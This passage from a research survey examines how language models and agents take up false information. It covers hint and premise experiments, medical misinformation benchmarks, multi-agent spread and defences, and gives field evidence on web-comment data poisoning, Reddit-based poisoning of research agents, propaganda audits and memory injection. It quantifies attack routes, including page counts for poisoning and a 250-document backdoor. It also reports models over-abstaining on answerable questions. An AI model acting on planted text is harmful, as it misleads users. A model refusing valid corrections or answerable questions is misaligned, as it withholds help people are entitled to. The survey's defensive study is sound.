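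| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Change with a false hint | Change with an uninformative hint | Change with a true hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 0 | −5 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | +7 | +5 | +30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | +18 | +10 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | +6 | +5 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | +12 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | +5 | 0 | +9 |

No model did worse with a false hint than with no hint, and five of the six did better. Chen and Liu suggest that any hint, even a wrong one, may prompt the weaker models to recheck their work. True hints helped the Claude models far more than false ones did, so these models were not simply ignoring hints.

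The table slightly overstates how robust the models are because it includes questions that a model got wrong without a hint. Every answer is either true or false, so a false hint on such a question only repeats the model's own mistake. GPT-5.1 had about 24 correct answers that a false hint could overturn. Each figure also comes from a single run in which one question is worth 1.6 points. Even so, Chen and Liu report that false hints typically overturned no more than two answers per model, far below the 75% in the minimum-wage type of test.

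Hedged wording and checkable answers are the obvious explanations for the different results, but the tests also differed in other ways. Chen and Liu used large commercial models and let them write before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues used smaller models, made them reply with a single letter and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Experiments that vary one feature at a time give better evidence about the cause.

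### Wording and hidden premises

Hedging a false claim seems to weaken its effect. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested a false statement about a colleague's access rights and found that hedged versions had almost no effect, unlike confident ones. This protection can disappear when an agent saves what it has read. The language model that condensed conversations into memory notes dropped the hedge, so the agent later retrieved hearsay as a confident, dated record.

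*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question took a claim for granted, across five levels. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B was accurate 72.7% of the time at the weakest level and 15.5% at the strongest. Medium reasoning raised its accuracy at the strongest level only to 29.6%. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B more, raising its accuracy at that level from 36.5% to 55.2%.

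A model can be more likely to accept a falsehood when a prompt assumes it in passing than when the prompt asserts it openly. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways to Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. When the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and asked for the truth, the model accepted it on one to four of the 25 facts, even if the prompt cited an invented source or claimed that everyone agreed. When the prompt assumed the falsehood in a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", the model accepted it on 18. Davide and Collovà describe the questions as identical across the five versions, but this example asks for a different fact, so the change of subject may account for some of the gap.

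In those 18 cases, the correct name was still detectable in the model's internal activity. When Davide and Collovà suppressed the internal signal for the false name in these and seven similar cases, the model gave the right answer in 11 of the 25.

According to *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models adopt an unsupported premise if they can use it to reach an answer, but ignore an equally unsupported one if it is irrelevant to the answer. This would help explain why an unsupported number can mislead a model when the question calls for a number. Rhetorical style appears to matter less. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite false facts in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and clickbait, and no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

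A model sometimes has no information to check a false premise against. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model made up an answer 69.1% of the time, while comparable Gemma and Llama models did so 43 and 56 percentage points less often. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

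Asking a model to check a question's premise before answering may not help much. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from an internet forum, about a quarter of which had false premises. Qwen2.5-7B gave those questions an average soundness score of 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the others.

### Authority and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and events, so that the models could not use knowledge from training to choose between them. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this affected the models' choices. Overall, the models preferred government bodies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repeating the claim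 from the less credible source could reverse these preferences, even though repetition added no new evidence.

A prompt can also repeat a false statement through a series of examples. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *FakeContext-Bench*, a test in which each prompt contains a false rule, several worked examples of it and then a question about the real world. One prompt gives an invented law in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, followed by a question about the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct calculation uses the change in velocity and gives 8 newtons, but the invented law gives 24.

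GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six recent models, gave the real-world answer to 49.6% of the 3,500 questions and followed the false rule on 40.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the false rule on 81.9%. Li and colleagues tested a set of Qwen3 models without assistant training and counted only the answers that matched either reality or the false rule. Among those answers, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised the share matching reality by 29.8 percentage points, while removing the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5.

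A model might also follow the invented law because it takes the examples as a request to play along. The model would be misreading the prompt, since the question is about the "actual" value of the force, but that is a different failure from believing false physics.

### False medical rules

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added a false statement supporting one wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Across 11 configurations of commercial, open-weight and specialist medical models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of initially correct answers became wrong.

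Statements with no source overturned 65.2% of correct answers. Making them look like a guideline or hospital document raised this only slightly, to 69.5%, but presenting them as a patient's belief cut it to 18.5%. Invented exceptions to medical rules were especially effective, overturning 64.1% of correct answers, compared with 20.9% for striking but irrelevant details.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the rate of overturned answers. The rate fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite became more accurate on the original questions. With longer reasoning, a model may apply a false rule more carefully.

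A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers then reviewed 89 responses. They judged 34 (38%) to be wrong, influenced by the false statement and potentially seriously harmful. This percentage is not an estimate of how often such prompts cause serious harm, because 84% of the sampled answers were wrong, well above the rate in the full test. In a separate check, reviewers confirmed that the original answer was still correct for 84.3% of the questions, so some of the apparent errors may have been defensible.

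The problem also occurs outside exam questions. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes how Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and clinical scenarios. The models' safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language.

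### A false fact among cooperating agents

Agents often read one another's conclusions, so a false claim given to one may spread to others. Becker and colleagues tested this with three copies of a model that discussed a question and then either voted or adopted the last speaker's answer. Some copies had read a false passage, but none had instructions to deceive. The researchers compared each discussion with a vote among three copies that had read the same mix of passages but never communicated.

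For a single model, a relevant false passage reduced accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages, true or false, usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points. In groups with one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On moral questions, discussion followed by a vote was 7 to 12 points worse than a vote alone, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, which would otherwise have outvoted it.

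Discussion became useful when at least two of the three agents had read the false passage. It then scored up to 24 points higher than a vote without discussion, although one of the three models tested benefited much less consistently than the others. Even after discussion, groups in which all three agents had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that had not.

The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often than other agents did, which gave them more occasions to switch to its answer. In a given disagreement, they were no more likely to switch to its answer than to any other dissenter's. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

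For the group experiments, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the tasks with two possible answers, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single model as the unconfirmed passages, so an average false passage would probably spread less.

### When a model should change its answer

A model that never changed its answer would pass all these tests, but it would also ignore the highway authority's notice that the bridge's limit had dropped to 10 tonnes. How readily a model should change its answer depends on its confidence in that answer and the reliability of the source.

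Suppose a question has four options and a model is 90% sure of A. It then reads a source that names B. Assume that the model's remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other three options, that the source, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options, and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's.

If the source is right 70% of the time, it names each wrong option 10% of the time. The chance that A is correct and the source names B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that B is correct and the source names it is 0.033 × 0.7 = 0.023. The chance that C or D is correct and the source names B is 0.067 × 0.1 = 0.007. These add up to 0.12, so the probability of A is now 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75, and the model should keep A as its answer, but with less confidence.

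If the source is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.31 for A and 0.66 for B, so B becomes the better answer. Under these assumptions, the model should switch when the source's reliability exceeds the model's own confidence, which is 90% here.

Agreement between independent sources can also justify switching from A to B. If two independent sources, each right 70% of the time, both name B, the probability of A falls to about 0.35 and that of B rises to 0.63. If the second source is a copy of the first, the probability of A is 0.75 and the answer should stay at A. A model that responds to repetition without checking whether the sources are independent will be too easy to fool.

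The assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers also matters. An attacker would normally choose the most tempting wrong answer. If every mistake by the 95% source fell on B, while the model's own doubt remained evenly spread, the probability of A would be 0.56 and the model should keep A. A source's good record also offers little protection if the source is honest about 95 bridges and lies about the important one.

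Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to factual questions and stated how often each claim's source had been right in the past. Four commercial models followed the source more often as its stated record improved, so they at least adjusted in the right direction. When a user and a more reliable source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user. The models also gave considerable weight to answers that appeared to come from a lookup tool.

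Shapira and colleagues then compared how well models resist users with how readily they accept good evidence. For half the questions, the added claim corrected a wrong answer the model had given. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer in 78% of cases and a reliable source's in 98%. Claude Opus 5 looked much more robust, adopting the user's answer in 21% of cases, but it adopted the reliable source's in only 27%, so it must have rejected close to half of the valid corrections, or more. A test that used only false claims would have ranked Opus 5 far ahead without showing that it also rejected many valid corrections.

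### What the defences gain and what they cost

The simplest defence is a warning. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 when the last speaker decided. With a true passage or none, accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues' warning about medical context reduced the rate of overturned answers by 10 to 14 points, but many errors remained.

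Warnings may do more harm when a model needs correcting. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts that told models to resist users' unsupported beliefs. The prompts made models less likely to follow users, but also less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Models had initially answered half of the questions wrong, so there were more opportunities to observe excessive caution.

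Wang and colleagues tested a stricter instruction that told models to use only applicable text, never correct it from outside knowledge, and abstain if the text was missing or contradictory. With inapplicable text, the rate of planted errors fell from 29.26% to 15.06%. Correct answers also fell, from 56.84% to 6.99%, because the models abstained on 78% of questions they could have answered unaided. When the prompt contained only the correct text, accuracy dropped from 98.68% to 91.26%. The instruction offered almost no protection from false but applicable text, because it told the models to trust such text.

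Models can leave most sound questions unanswered even without such an instruction. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* used a score for whether a question's premise looked sound and set a threshold for answering, aiming to answer no more than 15% of questions with false premises. Four of five models met the target on new questions with a statistical guarantee, but they answered only about 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

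Giving more weight to credible sources works only if the model can judge credibility and is not swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce the effect of repetition, cutting it by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. The facts were invented, so neither table was correct and the experiment could not measure accuracy. In real use, the method could cause errors if the repeated claims came from independent witnesses, or if a local resident knew about a new weight limit before it appeared on the government website.

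Comparing texts can help when at least one of them is correct. Zhou and colleagues gave models a true statement for the correct option alongside false statements for all the others. In this test, 18.7% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 51.5% when the model saw one false statement alone. The stronger commercial models stayed below 10%, but one of the other models reached 52%. Some retrieval systems answer from each passage separately before combining the results, which requires most of the passages to be uncorrupted.

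A model can also look for the missing evidence itself. On a set of very difficult questions, Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web, open pages and check whether the sources supported their answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers that a false statement overturned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. For the smaller Flash-Lite, it was still 40.7% with search. The questions come from a published test, so a search might sometimes have found the answer key instead of independent evidence. A web search can also return pages that contain new false claims.

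Software can replace judgement where exact rules exist. Chen and Liu gave models a tool that applied the official version rules, and accuracy rose to 99% or 100% on their full set of 240 questions, without any added hints. A model received the correct result but still gave the wrong verdict in only 2 of 1,440 responses. A general-purpose checker did much worse in Becker and colleagues' multi-agent discussions. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, and it reduced accuracy on moral questions by 7 or 8 points for two models. The added agent commented after the other agents had stated their answers.

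Training can teach a model when to follow the text in its prompt. Li and colleagues trained four small models on pairs of examples in which the prompt's rule applied to the question in one example but not in the other. The share of real-world answers on their test rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on a general test of learning from examples also rose, by 5.8 points, so learning to resist rules that didn't apply did not make the models ignore valid examples.

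Both kinds of example were necessary. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without the inapplicable rules, its share of real-world answers was 13.8 points lower than with the full method. An older method that only teaches models to follow examples cut Llama's share from 17.7% to 3.1%. To check whether their models had merely learned to reject any rule labelled "private", Li and colleagues changed the label to "official" while stating in both versions that the rule applied, and 96.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers stayed the same. Even after training, all four models followed the false rule more often than they gave the real-world answer.

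## Field evidence from the open web and from deployed assistants

In laboratory tests, researchers put the false text into the training data or the prompt themselves. An outside attacker has to get it there through the open web, where a crawler may miss the page, a filter may discard it or a search engine may rank it too low for it to be used. Much of the evidence on these steps combines real web pages with simulated attacks, because posting false text online would mislead the public.

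### How a web comment could reach training data

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated two ways to poison training data from the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than files, so anyone who buys an expired address on the list controls what later users download from it. The other route is through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many developers train on. However, Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training collection. They looked for a route elsewhere on the web and chose comment sections.

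Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment on a web page will end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through extraction and filtering software from the Dolma 3 project. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. The overall chance is

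0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection, which is how many Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor in their experiments. The table shows what happens to those pages at each step, with the filters split into three.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
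|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes an English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

The attacker would need to write only about 6,500 comments, because the other pages don't allow comments. Software could easily write that many. The attacker could write even fewer by commenting only on English pages, since the language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it.

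Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it probably is. HalfLife treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 23% accepted posts without an account. Websites may also block automated posts or delete them as spam. All the pages came from an existing crawl, so the estimate ignores the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. The figure of 250 may not apply to these comments, because they were much shorter than the documents in that experiment, which were about 1,700 tokens long.

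Graf and colleagues only simulated the injection, and they tested automated posting only on websites they ran themselves. Their 0.13% figure is therefore an estimate for one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. It is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

The wording of a comment made little difference to whether it passed the filters. Pages with real comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. Having a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their pass rate. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment passes presumably depends mostly on the text around it.

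Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. So rewriting would probably stop the gibberish backdoor but let most planted opinions through.

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they fail at the extraction step. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found no text advertisements. Most websites load advertisements only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside frames that keep their contents separate from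 the page's text. Little text appeared, and none of it came from advertisers.

### Reddit comments in research agents' reports

A false comment can affect an answer much sooner through retrieval than through training, because it doesn't have to pass training filters or wait for a training run. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell Tech study of agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. Sites with user-written content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The same few pages kept coming up however the question was worded, so one comment could influence answers to many questions.

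Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on three open-source agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model. The researchers' software intercepted real search results and altered one page's snippet by adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, when the page was returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
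|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures are the share that named the invention when the search had returned the altered page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%.

Results also depended on the subject. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. They never retrieved the altered page for questions about weight-loss supplements. Giving the agents whole Reddit threads instead of snippets reduced the planted text to less than 4% of what they retrieved. Even so, when about 130 words were added to the end of three threads per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports named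 the invented company or product.

The researchers chose the target page from the agents' own search records for the same questions, which gave the attacker an advantage. A real attacker would have to guess the page from ordinary searches, and moderators might delete the comment before an agent retrieved it. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models, which might be less likely to accept an unknown product.

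Zhang and colleagues counted how often commercial agents cited pages written by the public, because attacking the agents would have meant publishing false material. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited such pages in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI's equivalent in 3 of 748 (0.4%). These are minimum figures, since an agent can use a page without citing it, but they suggest that the two products differ greatly in their exposure.

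After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation. In response, Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation, using 460 questions adapted from such communities. The planted text reached the agent in 99 cases, and the agent's report mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 (10% of all questions). The moderators' accounts are evidence of real attempts, but nobody measured whether those attempts changed what commercial assistants told people.

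Blocking all sites with publicly written content stops the attack but also removes genuine first-hand accounts, which people often want when they ask about brunch. Filters that look for odd-sounding text would be more likely to remove genuine comments than the planted text, which was slightly more fluent.

### Audits of state-backed propaganda

Most of the evidence from live assistants concerns propaganda. A much-studied source is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The network republishes posts from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels in bulk, and writes nothing of its own. According to Hershkovitz, its material also appears in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training.

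An early audit examined whether models repeated claims from Storm-1516, a different Russian operation that runs fake local news sites. Lawfare reports that in July 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading models repeated these claims 31.75% of the time.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that NewsGuard worked on with an American broadcaster. They asked chatbots about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, once neutrally and once as if the story were true. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An answer succeeded only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

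*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation, by the British think tank Demos. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) uses claims chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, records which sources assistants cited during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

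| Audit | Answers | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 180 from six chatbots | False story not fully debunked | about 25% |
| Miller | 3,000 from five models | Answer served the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| Miller | the same 3,000 | Answer used its claims without flagging the source | 30.9% |
| GDI | 128 from Claude Sonnet 5 | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70% |
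| GDI | the same 128 | Claim presented as true | 20% |
| GDI | 128 from Mistral Large | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 71% |
| GDI | the same 128 | Claim presented as true | 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | Answer cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

These rates measure different things. An answer can cite a Russian state source without endorsing it, or repeat a claim in order to question it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. That answer counts towards Claude's 70%, though it is arguably a good one. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Demos study, adds that 52% of answers directly rebutted the falsehoods.

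Asking a question once is also unreliable. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits overstated how often chatbots spread Kremlin propaganda, mainly because they tested too few models with too few questions. In their own larger study, leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite it than previous work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's account, they questioned it more than half the time.

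Few audits measure how people would have fared without AI. NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, and counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. It held the chatbots to a similar standard, counting any challenge to the story as a pass, and they failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

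### Deliberate seeding or a lack of better sources?

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because someone planted it for chatbots to find, or because there are no other sources on the subject. Blocking known propaganda sites should help against planting, while a lack of sources calls for publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects. Both explanations can be true of the same answer.

Miller argues that the Russian operation built its sites for machines to read. In the Demos study, 98% of the pages examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and the writing was full of statistics and free of hedging. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six but rejects the claim that Russia designed the sites for AI. The permissions are weak evidence of intent, since some common website software grants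 them by default. Confident prose full of figures might equally be meant for human readers.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a case where the intent is clearer. An advertising firm, paid through subcontracts by the Israeli government, created a website for a fake American think tank as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The site published more than half a million words in nine days. Nobody has shown that it changed any chatbot's answers.

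Online content can also mislead AI systems without anyone intending it to. Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea that came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. As far as anyone knows, the joke's author had no interest in AI.

Several findings suggest that what auditors see is due mainly to a lack of reliable sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The Latvian study found no increase in citations of hostile-state sources as the election approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. A search in Russian is more likely to find Russian state media, regardless of who wrote the material or why. These findings do not rule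 out seeding that started well before the election, as the Pravda network's did.

The difference between NPR's 25% and GDI's 70% also gives this view some support, but only limited support. NewsGuard had already investigated all the stories in NPR's test, whereas GDI looked for claims that mainstream outlets had ignored, but much of the difference comes from scoring. GDI's 70% includes answers that carried a warning, and the shares that presented the claim as true were 20% and 34%.

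GDI also tested a remedy for seeding by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. It compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 without the list and 13 with it). The sample is too small to detect a modest benefit, but if the listed sites were the only source of the claims, blocking them should have produced a large improvement. Other sites may have copied the claims.

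### Activists, advertisers and security companies

Some people now poison AI systems as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says they aim to make future models less useful by feeding them enough bad material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the Reddit community r/poison started in January and had gained 46,000 followers by August 2026. A Reddit spokesperson quoted in the article calls the community r/poisonai.

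The movement's best-known success is a false report of Donald Trump's death. Reddit posts claimed that he had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated this as fact when people asked whether the president was dead. The posts were obviously false, and one also reported that Vice President JD Vance had died aged 205. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the content clearly satire.

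This was a real effect on a public product, but not the one the activists say they want. DuckDuckGo's summaries draw on search results, so the false report almost certainly came from retrieval and is not evidence that anyone has damaged a model's weights. The summary later returned to normal.

Doing so would be much harder. If each of the 46,000 followers wrote 100 posts of 200 tokens, they would produce 920 million tokens, less than 0.1% of a one-trillion-token collection before any filtering. Most followers of an online community write far less. General damage to a model probably requires a larger share, though a coordinated group might manage to plant a falsehood about an obscure subject.

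Advertisers have a stronger incentive to succeed. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that Chinese online shops sell GEO software for about $520 to $4,765 per three months. One provider told state media that it had more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. These are a seller's claims. In a test of one such tool, an industry insider used it to publish an article about a smart wristband that does not exist, and two hours later a major Chinese model recommended the wristband and cited the article. Retraining takes far longer than two hours, so the model must have retrieved the page.

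Security companies also have a commercial interest in the threats they report. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, describes research by one of them, Lasso Security, on steering AI answers through ordinary web content. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with a Lasso researcher, reports that a made-up medical claim reached AI answers with a 98% success rate "in some cases". That is a best case, so it is weak evidence of the average rate. Zhang and colleagues' overall rates of 22% to 37% are a better guide, even though they come from a simulation, because the paper reports its questions, number of runs and scoring.

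### False facts in an agent's memory

An agent that saves what it reads can act on a false claim long after reading it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains text too small for a person to notice. The text names a company as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company, with nothing in the conversation to link the advice to the page.

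Forcepoint's scenario is a threat model, an account of what an attacker could do. TechRadar says that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it describes no case of a criminal using one against a member of the public.

In laboratory tests on three models that are now old, an attack called MINJA used ordinary queries to plant false records in an agent's memory, without direct access to it. The attack succeeded in planting the records more than 95% of the time and produced the intended wrong result more than 70% of the time. A January 2026 paper on agents that handle medical records cautioned that these figures came from idealised conditions. In a real deployment, for instance, an agent's memory might already hold many correct records that compete with the false one.

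*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a live trial that came closer to real use. Six agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests while others looked for weaknesses. They found ten vulnerabilities and observed six kinds of safe behaviour. The trial shows that agents of this type have exploitable flaws outside scripted tests, but the attackers were invited colleagues, so it can't show how often strangers would attack such agents.

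Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source and a risk score. If a new memory contradicts an old one, for example by naming a different official travel provider, the system would hold the new one until the user confirms it. This check wouldn't help when the false fact is the first one the agent learns about a subject.

### Did the falsehood come from the weights or from a web page?

Outsiders can rarely tell where a deployed assistant's false answer came from. All six chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, for example, so a wrong answer might have come from a web page, from training or from both.

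Citations do not always show what an assistant's answer is based on. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without a citation could still rest on a retrieved page. NPR describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

Dates can sometimes show whether a falsehood came from a model's training data or from web search. The false stories in NPR's mid-July test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the newest were probably too recent to be in any model's weights. For older falsehoods, a tester can ask the same question with web search switched off, if the product allows it. A developer can also search the training data, but outsiders can do this only for the few models whose data is public.

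Some field evidence points to an effect through training, though nobody was targeting AI. NPR reports a study in *Nature* which found that models describe China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The same pattern holds for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think that control of the national media has given these governments some influence over what models say in the national language. If so, decades of ordinary censorship may have shaped models more than any recent campaign to poison them. Accurate text can also influence models through training. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

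Audits also start from falsehoods that somebody has already identified, so they are unlikely to find a planted preference or a backdoor. If a backdoor's trigger appeared in one question in a million, an audit as large as the Latvian one, with 18,263 questions, would have less than a 2% chance of including it. If it did, the auditors would probably record the result as an ordinary mistake.

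## How recovery without manual repair is defined and measured

DuckDuckGo's AI summary stopped reporting Donald Trump's death after a while. Whether that counts as autonomous recovery depends on who or what corrected it, and on how close to normal the service must be to count as recovered. Standards bodies and researchers set these criteria differently, so two systems described as recovering by themselves may have passed very different tests.

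### What the definitions require

In *ISO 25010*, the international standard for software quality, recoverability is one of four parts of reliability. The other three are faultlessness (working without faults in normal operation), availability (being usable when needed) and fault tolerance (working as intended despite a fault). Recoverability is how well a system can recover the affected data after a failure and "re-establish the desired state". For example, a payment system is fault-tolerant if a second server takes over so quickly that no payment fails, and recoverable if payments stop for ten minutes and then resume with every balance correct.

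A note on the software-quality site arc42 links recoverability to how long a product is unavailable after a failure. Neither the definition nor the note requires the system to recover on its own, so an engineer can also re-establish the desired state by restoring a backup by hand.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25045 (2010), takes human help into account and has two measures. For "resiliency", testers disturb a system with faults from a list of common types. For the "autonomic recovery index", they answer set questions about how well the system detected, analysed and resolved each disturbance without human intervention. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard in February 2026, but it is much older than today's language models and lists only ordinary operating faults. Testers interested in poisoned data or false web pages would probably have to add them to the list.

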